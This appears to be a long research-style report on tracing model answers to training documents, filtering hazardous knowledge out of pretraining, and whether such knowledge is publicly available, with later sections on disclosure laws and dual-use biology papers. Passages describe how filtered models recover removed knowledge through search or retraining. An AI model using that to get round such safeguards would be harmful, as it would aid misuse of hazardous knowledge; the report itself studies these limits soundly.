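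*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library for attribution from the research group EleutherAI. The team tested four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times with different data missing. The most accurate was MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). The influence formula uses only the finished model, but MAGIC works backwards through training. It saves the model's state during training, measures how the answer's loss depends on the final weights, then goes back through the updates one by one. At each update it calculates how that loss would have changed if each document had counted for slightly more or less.

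The October 2026 release page for EleutherAI's *Bergson* gives newer results, again for GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, but with somewhat different versions of some methods. It also shows how much the loss on a test passage rose when the researchers retrained the model without the 1% of documents a method ranked highest, compared with removing 1% at random.

| Method | Agreement with retraining, June 2026 | Agreement with retraining, October 2026 | Extra loss after removing the top 1% |
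|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.931 | 0.100 |
| SOURCE (approximates MAGIC from a few saved states) | 0.387 | 0.473 | 0.071 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.070 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.276 | 0.045 |
| BM25 keyword search | not tested | 0.220 | 0.062 |

Keyword search poorly predicts the effects of removing training data across the whole corpus, but removing the top 1% of its ranking did 62% as much damage as removing the top 1% of MAGIC's. Someone who only wants a shortlist of likely sources may lose less by using a method that needs little compute than the whole-corpus correlations suggest.

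In its introduction to the *Bergson* library, EleutherAI says that MAGIC takes as much compute as three to five training runs and reaches a correlation above 0.9 "in well-behaved settings". Faster methods take about as much compute as one run and reach about 0.3. A setting is well behaved if training is what Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution* calls "meta smooth", which roughly means that giving a document slightly more weight has a small and steady effect on the finished model. EleutherAI warns that this is less true in the early steps of pretraining.

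That restriction is serious because the availability claim is largely about knowledge from pretraining. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried MAGIC on small models they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As the program worked backwards through the 30,518 steps of one run, the quantity it tracked grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth produced usable numbers, but their agreement with retraining was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, agreement was 0.86 to 0.99.

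Lee and colleagues also ranked the same blocks of text in training runs that differed only in details such as the random seed. The rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09, so a document that mattered greatly in one run had no special importance in another. Rankings of broad kinds of text were more consistent. Arithmetic problems with worked solutions stood out in run after run, and models retrained without them solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of text at random. An investigator could therefore say with some confidence that a model learned a skill from worked examples, but not that it had to learn it from one particular page. Support does not have this weakness because it does not depend on the model.

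The most direct way to check a trace is to retrain the model from scratch without the passages it identifies, but Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call retraining "intractable in most practical settings". They did it for four generated sentences, using a small model trained on 2 million tokens of literary text. Their method briefly trains the model towards a sentence and, separately, away from it, then finds the training passages whose loss differs most between the two resulting models. Removing up to 100 of these passages, or 0.6% of the training set, raised the loss on the sentences more than removing passages chosen by keyword search, Gecko or TrackStar. A test on four sentences and such a small model is weak evidence about tracing a leading model.

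### Removing the sources of a behaviour

Even a method that passes such tests may not find documents whose removal changes a model's behaviour. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI alignment research website, Rosser and Lee describe trying to remove seven behaviours from a version of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The behaviours included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 documents and ranked the documents for each behaviour by several methods, including EK-FAC and a language model that read every document. They then removed the top 10% (25% in a second round) and fine-tuned the model again.

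For most of the behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model use them any less. Removing bold type from the training data did not reduce its use in answers either. The main exception was refusal, which became less common.

Inaccurate rankings were only part of the problem. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Each method then chose 6,000 documents to remove. The language model that read the documents found 97% of the risky examples, and removing its choices eliminated the misaligned answers. EK-FAC found 71%, but removing its choices lowered the rate only to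 12.2%, compared with 13.9% after random removal.

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that fine-tuning mostly brought out habits the model had acquired earlier. All the behaviours except refusal appeared to some degree when they fine-tuned it on coding problems alone, and removal worked somewhat better when they started from a version that had skipped an intermediate stage of training. The search covered only the last stage of training, so the documents that taught the habits may not have been among the candidates.

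These results may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. Many kinds of text can bring out a habit such as validating feelings, but a rare fact has to come from documents that state or imply it, so removing those documents may be more effective. A common fact could be harder to remove, because many documents in the pretraining corpus that state it may remain after the top-ranked ones are removed.

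There is little evidence from pretraining itself. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which other researchers traced a small model's toxic language through its pretraining data. Discarding the most influential 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Suppressing particular toxic words and their immediate context during training cut it by 75% to 90%, so whole documents had been the wrong unit to remove.

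Quirke and colleagues ran the closest test for hazardous knowledge. They took a model whose developers had kept text related to a proxy benchmark for biosecurity out of its training, and fine-tuned it on such text. Removing the 10% of tokens ranked highest by MAGIC, an attribution method, raised the model's loss on the benchmark by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random removal. This shows that attribution can find text that matters for such knowledge. But the researchers had added the knowledge themselves in a short fine-tuning run, and they wanted to find text worth filtering, not to test whether the knowledge was public.

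### What attribution is useful for

Matlin and colleagues argue in a November 2026 position paper that attribution should help developers decide what to train on next. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from, but if attribution reveals a general property of helpful data, developers can test that property on new text and use it again. They propose a test in which selection rules found through attribution must outperform less compute-intensive ways of choosing data when both use the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution. They have not run this test, and they accept that their position fails if the rules do not perform better.

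They also explain what each kind of evidence can show. Influence scores are evidence about which data contributed to a behaviour. If the highest-scoring documents share a topic, that topic is only a possible explanation, because shared words or a shared source could produce the same scores. A retraining experiment can show that changing the data changes the model, but the researcher's explanation may still be wrong.

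Matlin and colleagues limit their argument to influence and exclude searching for documents that support an answer. Their case for attribution therefore doesn't support using it to prove that knowledge was public, even if they are right about training.

### Who can run a trace

Tracing influence requires the training corpus and usually the model's weights. Developers have both for their own models, but outsiders have both only for fully open models, such as OLMo 3. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used Bergson to trace OLMo 3's performance on social reasoning tests to regions of its training data. The project's website, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara*, links to influence scores for individual documents, so other researchers can examine them.

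For many other downloadable models, including Llama and Qwen, outsiders can get only the finished weights. MAGIC and SOURCE also need states saved during training. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can therefore use these methods on such models only to study fine-tuning they do themselves.

Outsiders with even less access can train a stand-in on the same data and trace the answer through that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested this in several situations:

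- If they knew the general type of network, a stand-in of the same type gave similar influence scores, even when its size was different.
- If they could question the model but did not know its type, stand-ins of the wrong type failed, even after training to imitate the model's answers.
- If they knew the design but had no trained model, scores from an untrained network were still somewhat informative.

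The success of untrained networks suggests that these scores partly reflect resemblance between texts, which does not depend on what the model has learned.

Zhang and colleagues assume in every case that the outsider has the whole training set. They note that missing data would undermine attribution more than missing details of the model would. Missing data is the main obstacle for commercial language models, because outsiders usually know a model's general type but not its full training data. Training a stand-in model on a leading model's corpus would also be extremely expensive.

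For most commercial models, only the developer can in practice trace which training documents influenced an answer, and the developer has a stake in the result. Outsiders without the training data can search the web for pages that support an answer, but they cannot tell whether the model learned it there. Because different tracing methods rank the same documents differently, a developer's published list of sources would be hard to evaluate unless outsiders could repeat the trace.

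### Models built to show their sources

Some researchers have tried to avoid these difficulties by designing models that label the sources of their outputs. In *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model learns a tag for each dataset during training. When a developer puts a special marker before a question, the model answers and then adds the tag of the dataset it associates with the answer. In tests with five datasets and two base models, the tag was right about 96% of the time. A separate small model trained to sort the answers by dataset was right about 98% of the time, but was much less reliable on single-letter answers.

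DebugLM traces an answer to a dataset, not a document. Mo and colleagues considered tagging every training example but rejected the idea because it would take too many resources and fit poorly with how models learn. A dataset tag may help a developer find the source of an unwanted behavior, but a tag meaning "web pages" would not show that any page gives the Alder Bridge's opening date. Developers also cannot add tags to an existing model without training it further.

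*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a model design that builds each prediction mainly from a few learned patterns called prototypes. Training keeps each prototype close to a group of similar passages. The design makes attribution about 500 times faster than ordinary gradient methods that use the same amount of memory. On standard tests, PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights either beat comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average.

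A prototype stands for a cluster of passages rather than a single source. Each prediction includes a remainder that the prototypes don't explain, and when that remainder is large, the listed passages account for little of the output. PRISM explains predictions one token at a time, and Ley and colleagues list attribution to whole documents as future work.

The largest of these models is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and comes from Guide Labs, a company where some of PRISM's designers also work. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report that it can link any group of generated words to words in the prompt, to concepts from a library of over 33,000, and to training data. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and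 colleagues describe the link to training data as retrieving "similar training data", which may not support the output.

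## What models trained without the dangerous documents show

To find out whether a model's knowledge came from certain documents, a developer can train two models the same way, but leave the documents out of one model's training data, and then ask both models the same questions. This directly measures the influence of a whole class of documents rather than a single page.

Removing a whole class of documents also avoids the problem of duplicates. The news report and the local history both give the Alder Bridge's opening date, and a filter that takes out every document mentioning the bridge removes both. If a model trained on the remaining documents can't give the date, the original model's knowledge of it depended on the removed documents.

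The comparison shows that, on average over hundreds of questions, a kind of knowledge depends on a kind of document, but it does not identify the source of any particular answer. A negative result is also hard to interpret. If the model still gives the right date, the filter may have missed a page, or the model may have inferred the date from training data about similar bridges.

### The proxy test

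The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses stand-in questions because publishing a test made of real weapons instructions would be dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 of these questions, each with four options, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The questions don't ask for dangerous knowledge itself, but for facts close to it: things a person would need to learn first, facts about a neighbouring subject, or one component of the whole. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

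WMDP is a poor sample for testing the availability claim. Its designers took out sensitive and export-controlled information, and describe some of the biology questions as mostly covering what "a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". The answers to questions that are safe to publish are likely to have been published already. An experiment with WMDP can therefore show where a model learned this milder material, but the dispute is largely about the material the designers left out.

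### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives the fullest account of a filtering experiment. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. The models had the same design and training settings, so the researchers could attribute differences in their scores to the data.

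The researchers started with 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's designers had collected, including some that the biology questions were based on. A language model extracted about 6,000 technical terms from part of this collection, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. It flagged roughly 8% of the web documents. The strong filter discarded every flagged document. The weak filter also discarded all the flagged web documents, but in the last stage of training a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless. Both filters removed a lot of harmless text because the researchers preferred that to missing relevant documents. Running the classifier on both stages used the most compute of any option they tried, and it added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

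Models can pass multiple-choice tests without knowledge of the subject. On WMDP's biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each option separately, without presenting the options together.

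| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, multiple choice (guessing scores 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology proxy, options scored separately (guessing scores 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed between 42% and 50% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of the remaining margin may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, and some from knowledge in documents the filters missed. The weak filter's multiple-choice score was 1.4 points lower, but that gap is within the sampling error for 868 questions.

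Filtering hardly changed general ability. On an exam covering 57 subjects, the largest drop was under two percentage points, and the weak filter lowered the score by about a tenth of a point. But the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public biology test, and they acknowledge that their models are less capable than other open models of similar size.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

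Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar comparison at Anthropic. A classifier scored each document in a pretraining corpus for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on an equally large filtered corpus. They describe the models' size only as "medium".

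Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each) and caused no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance and left two-thirds of them.

The effect may have been smaller because the filter was less closely matched to the test. *Deep Ignorance* built its filter from papers that included the sources of the questions, and accepted the loss of much harmless text. Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. They tried six kinds of classifier, and a large language model with written instructions was the best at sorting sample documents. But when they used it to recheck documents their smaller classifier had flagged, the filtered model's WMDP score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect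 that the samples, which a language model had written, differ too much from real training documents.

So a small drop after filtering doesn't show that the remaining knowledge came from harmless documents. The filter may have missed many of the dangerous ones.

### Filtering word by word

Both experiments kept or discarded whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while letting them learn biology. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on educational web pages, in which a classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the researchers left the marked tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those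 tokens with a placeholder so the model could not read them.

With the medical tokens hidden, their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. On two sets of medical exam questions, filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

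Rathi and Radford explain the advantage of filtering tokens rather than whole documents with an example from GPT-2, which learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted French phrases. A model can learn part of a subject from pages about something else, so a search limited to French documents would have missed the sources of GPT-2's French.

The study's classifier looked for text that contains medical knowledge, but Rathi and Radford note that other text can improve a model's medical ability without containing any. Such text often ranked near the top in the tracing experiments on single facts. But removing text for its content alone brought the exam scores close to chance. Most of what a small model knows about a whole subject therefore seems to come from text about that subject.

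It is uncertain whether this holds for leading models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, describes its K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-weight-class model, over 1,000 times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. This can't replace a test on a model trained from scratch, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of an earlier model, K3, according to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi website, and may retain what K3 learned in pretraining.

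### How far this supports the claim

For factual knowledge of the kind WMDP tests, the filtering experiments support the availability claim's first premise, that a model's answers restate identifiable training documents. *Deep Ignorance* tentatively suggests that such knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents", whereas habits such as toxic language don't depend on precise facts and are harder to filter out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Consistent with this, Rosser and Lee failed to remove most habits by deleting documents.

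The support is indirect, because the experiments show that the answers depended on the removed documents, not that those documents state the answers. A filter that discards 8% of a corpus also removes vocabulary and background that a model might need to understand the remaining pages. A model might also have worked out an answer by combining several removed documents, none of which stated it. Ruling this out would require finding a supporting document for each question, and the scores from *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic don't identify such documents.

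Excluding data from the training corpus is not always enough to keep the knowledge out of a model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) both found that excluded knowledge can persist or return in models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text.

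The experiments don't show whether a person could have found the removed text and used it. A simple program picked out the relevant documents from hundreds of millions, but it used a list of some 6,000 technical terms, which the researchers could compile only because specialists had already collected thousands of relevant papers. A beginner with a search engine would start without that list and, unlike the program, would have to understand the documents and choose between pages that disagreed.

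### Filtered models that can look things up

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of scientific papers in the WMDP collection. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract alongside each question, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, according to the team's post on the paper.

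*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way of confining unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that developers can delete, and predicts that this method will have the same weakness. Many current chatbots can search the web, so a filtered model can regain much of what it lost if the removed text is easy to find. How much it would regain in practice is unclear, because the test supplied the correct abstract every time. A model searching for itself would have to find that abstract among irrelevant and contradictory pages.

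*Deep Ignorance* makes the sceptics' argument in a footnote, saying that a model probably offers limited uplift when a search tool can find the harmful text, since people could use the search tool themselves. This is right for the paper's test, in which a non-expert holding the abstract could answer as easily as the model. It is less convincing for a long task. A model with web access might think of search terms, discard the bad pages and explain the good ones for a beginner who might manage none of this alone.

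The availability claim therefore affects how useful filtering is. Suppose a developer removes everything about sourdough from a model's training data. If hundreds of websites explain sourdough well, a baker whose chatbot can search the web will still get a good recipe, so the filter achieves little. If the only good explanations are in old trade journals, under titles that don't mention bread, the chatbot may never find them, and the filter makes a real difference. But then the baker probably wouldn't have found them either, so the unfiltered model was providing something the baker couldn't easily get elsewhere.

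A developer would have trouble arguing both that filtering makes a model with web search much less dangerous and that the unfiltered model added nothing to what users could find themselves. The harder the removed text is to find or use, the stronger the case for filtering and the weaker the claim that the unfiltered model added nothing.

If a model with a search tool can find and interpret the journals but the baker can't, filtering provides little protection, and the model still adds a great deal to what the baker could do alone. So if a filtered model recovers its knowledge by searching, that doesn't prove a person could have done the same.

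Filtering can still be worthwhile when the text is easy to find. Someone may run a downloaded model without web access, and filtering takes less than 1% of training compute, so even modest protection could justify it. For models that stay on a developer's own servers, *Deep Ignorance* also suggests giving everyone the filtered model but connecting it to a database of the removed knowledge only for trusted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need. Restricting the database would add little protection if everyone else could find the same documents with an ordinary search and use them just as well.

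## What counts as publicly available

Finding a document in the training corpus shows that the developer had a copy, but not that the document was ever public, that it is public now, or that a particular person would find it.

Suppose a model learned the Alder Bridge's opening date from a page on a county council's website. The page was public in 2015, when anyone could read it. If the council has since taken it down, it is no longer public, even though the model's developer still has a copy. If the page is still up, its title may be "Highways Sub-Committee, Minutes, Part 3". A bridge historian might find it in ten minutes, while a schoolchild might never find it, or might trust a tourist site with a different date instead. Findability is how likely a given person is to locate a public document and recognise that it is relevant and correct, so it depends on both the reader and the document.

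The availability claim's second premise holds only if the documents behind an answer are public now, because people can't use a page they can't read in place of a chatbot. The documents must also be older than the model's answers. People post chatbot answers online, so someone who searches after a model's release may mistake the model's own words for an independent source.

### Paywalls, deleted pages and forgotten theses

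It seems fair to call a research paper behind a paywall public, because anyone can buy it. But the price keeps some readers out, and a web search may show only the abstract, which doesn't help someone looking for a detail in the methods section.

A paywalled paper can also enter a training corpus through a free copy posted elsewhere. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, both published under EU law, each state that the company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, does not get around paywalls. Both also list document-sharing sites among the places the crawler visits. If someone has uploaded a free copy of the paper to such a site, the model can learn from it, and a trace would lead to that copy.

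OpenAI says it collected data from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, which is long enough for many pages to have disappeared. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that both companies trained on, may still hold a page that its owner deleted years ago. That page is still technically public, but to find it, a reader would need to know its old address or be able to write software that searches billions of pages.

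The web addresses of official documents change too. Michigan State University's library catalogue lists the July 2001 address of the U.S. Department of Justice's *1997 report on the availability of bombmaking information* and gives a forwarding link for current access. The full text is also in a collection of files that programmers use to test document-reading software. Anyone who knows that the report exists can get it quickly, but few people would think to look in the test collection.

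Licensed archives can contain both published and unpublished material. A newspaper's back issues were sold to the public when they came out, and may now be in a subscription database and a few libraries. The same archive may include notes that the paper never printed. OpenAI's summary mentions partnerships that can include "non-publicly available content, such as archives and metadata", which could refer to either kind of material. Anthropic reports that part of its corpus comes from "acquired physical texts". If these are printed books, most were presumably public in the ordinary sense that people could buy or borrow them. But a book that no search engine has indexed is hard to find unless you already know its title.

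An obscure thesis or a page in a foreign language can be open to everyone and still be very hard to find. The only thesis on the Alder Bridge may be in a single university library. Anthropic's summary lists Basque, Breton and Korean among its training languages. If the bridge's opening date appears only on a Breton page, a model may be able to give it to someone who asks in English and would never have searched in Breton. The source is public, as the second premise requires, but the third premise is false, because the person could not have done as well alone.

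*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of access for newly created data on pathogens. The lowest tier has no restrictions and would hold the vast majority of biological data. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would run their programs in a secure computing facility and take away only results that had passed a check. Such data would be available to researchers without being public. The proposal would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak, so a dataset's availability could change over time.

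### Data the public never had

A system card is a developer's description of a model's training and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists public web pages, "public and private datasets" and text generated by other models as training data. The company's crawler does not access pages that require a password or sign-in. If the training data contains text from behind a login, that text therefore came from another source, such as a private dataset.

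The card covers all this in one paragraph, and the summaries that EU law requires are somewhat more specific.

| Kind of data | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl and others | Common Crawl and others, including some from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed content | Partnerships that may include non-public archives | Yes, text and images |
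| Other private datasets | Yes, without names | Yes, without names |
| User conversations | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Yes, where users allow it or send feedback |
| Machine-generated text | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models | Yes, partly from models not on the market |
| Other | Material written by staff, vendors and hired professionals | Acquired physical texts |

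Text that professionals wrote for training is the clearest example of data the public never had. If a trace finds only such text in support of an answer, the developer has to find a public source elsewhere. One may well exist, since a baker paid to write about sourdough will mostly write what is already in baking books. So a trace to private text does not disprove the claim that the knowledge was already public, but it becomes evidence against that claim if the same search also covered the public part of the corpus and found no support there.

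Developers may pay for such text because they want clear examples of a task done well, even if every fact in them is already in print. OpenAI says professionals created examples of "real-world knowledge work" to improve how the model helps with it. Payment alone therefore doesn't show that the web lacks the information.

User conversations can contain information that users never wrote down anywhere else. A baker might tell a chatbot her grandmother's trick for rescuing an over-proved loaf. If the company trains on that conversation and the model retains the trick, the model may be the only place where a stranger can get it. OpenAI reports filtering training data to reduce personal information, but that kind of filter isn't meant to remove baking tricks.

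Machine-generated text adds a step to the investigation, because a generated paragraph may paraphrase a public page or contain an inference that no page states. To find out which, an investigator would have to search for a public page with the same content or trace the paragraph back through the model that wrote it. OpenAI lists adding data in fields where "specialized training data is comparatively scarce" as one use of its specialised models. Public originals are also likely to be hardest to find in those fields. Whether a chatbot that anyone can use should count as a public source is a separate question, which depends on the baseline.

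These disclosures rule out one general argument for the availability claim, that a model trained only on public text can only repeat public text. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because both learned partly from text that was not public. The summaries give the amount of data by type, such as text or images, but not by source, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was private. They also don't show whether any of the private text concerns hazardous subjects, and it might all be contracts and mathematics problems.

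### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The duty began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a provider that fails to comply could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

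*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with sections on the model, its data sources and how the provider processed the data. Its main purpose is to help people such as authors and publishers enforce their rights. The Act asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", partly because developers want to keep some information confidential. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, written by the lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) when the template came out, described it as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

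The form would be hard to use to check for a single document. It has three size ranges for text, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. A web page of 1,000 tokens would be less than one ten-billionth of such a corpus.

The most promising part of the form concerns websites. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, explains that developers must list the sites from which they took the most data. OpenAI describes only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic does the same and adds that they include "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". Neither names any website that its crawler visited. A full list would help an investigator decide where to look. But a large site can have millions of pages, and developers discard duplicates and filter out much of what they collect, so the council's website might be on the list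 even if the page about the Alder Bridge never reached the model.

Compliance was slow at first. Blankvoort and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab searched exhaustively and found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* website listed 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. The lab grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 received C and D+. A summary shared by two models from the French developer Pleias received A+ on both measures, so the form allows a much fuller answer. The AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied.

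California's AB 2013, a law passed in 2024 that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. As enacted, developers must list the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data in them and roughly how many items they contain. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any of the datasets and whether they used machine-generated data. The disclosure about buying and licensing helps distinguish some private data from text that anyone can read. But developers only have to describe datasets, so they can comply without identifying any individual document.

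Neither law, then, gives outsiders enough detail to check whether a particular document was in a corpus, let alone whether it was public. They can check only if the developer publishes the corpus itself, as the Allen Institute for AI does.

### Dual-use research on an open server

Another way to test the premise is to measure how much sensitive material the public literature contains. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* for bioRxiv, a free website where biologists post papers before journals review them. They looked for dual-use content, meaning research with legitimate purposes that someone could also misuse.

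The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language papers from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search based on official US and international control lists kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. The language model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from US policy on dual-use research, three came from US rules on pathogens with pandemic potential, and the researchers devised the other five. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

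The researchers flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If those 1,000, the most recent of the 2,361, were typical of the rest, about 1% of the original collection would be flagged. As a check, they also scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected. These averaged 0.02 across the criteria, compared with 1.16 for the papers the search had kept.

The count is less solid than this contrast suggests. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, depending on the criterion. By the usual standard, scores are reliable if agreement is at least 0.80, and good enough for exploratory work if it is at least about 0.67. Eight criteria met the lower threshold and none met the higher one. The two criteria with the lowest agreement were ones that the researchers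 had devised. A high average on any one of the 17 criteria was enough to flag a paper, so inconsistent scoring could add papers to the total. The choice of model mattered even more. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. No large group of human experts checked which model's scores were more accurate.

Sharma and colleagues read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed sensitive content in the full papers, which contain most of the technical detail and are also free on bioRxiv. But a high score for an abstract doesn't mean that the paper would answer a particular question, and they didn't compare the papers with a model's answers. They also didn't measure what a reader could do with the content, and they say explicitly that their method maps the availability of information, not "operational capability".

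Both sides of the dispute could use the result. Sceptics can point out that sensitive research is on a website anyone can read for free. But Sharma and colleagues worry that language models can summarise and adapt such papers for people with little expertise, though the study did not test this. If they are right, models add something even when every paper is public.

One of their proposals would leave papers partly public. Journals could keep abstracts open and show detailed methods only to researchers who had proved their identity, much as some genetic databases do now. Anyone who traced an answer to such a paper would have to specify which part of it supported the answer.

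### The 1997 inquiry into bomb-making information

The US government once investigated a similar claim about bomb-making information. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing such information for criminal purposes. Congress dropped the ban from its 1996 terrorism law and asked for a study of how much of the information was already public. The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) assigned the study to a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the federal agency that investigates explosives.

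The committee concluded that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions from ordinary reference books, underground publishers and the internet. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications mainly on the subject, and one member found more than 110 texts through a single website. These searches are better evidence that the information was easy to find than a search by someone who already has a chatbot's answer, because the committee started with only the topic.

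The committee's findings are weaker evidence that readers could use the texts. It established that the texts existed and were easy to get, but did not test whether they were correct. Its summary covers weapons of mass destruction as well as bombs, but the committee said only that the nuclear publications "purport to provide" relevant information, and it knew of no working nuclear device built from published instructions. It also reported that two boys, aged 11 and 14, were badly burned trying to follow instructions they had found online.

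The U.S. Department of Justice did not conclude that spreading the information was harmless just because it was already public. Investigators had often found such literature among bombers' belongings, and the FBI expected it to keep playing a significant part in attacks. The department admitted that it had no data on how much the literature had contributed to a recent rise in bombings. It mostly inferred use from possession, which is suggestive but doesn't show that the bombers would have failed without the texts.

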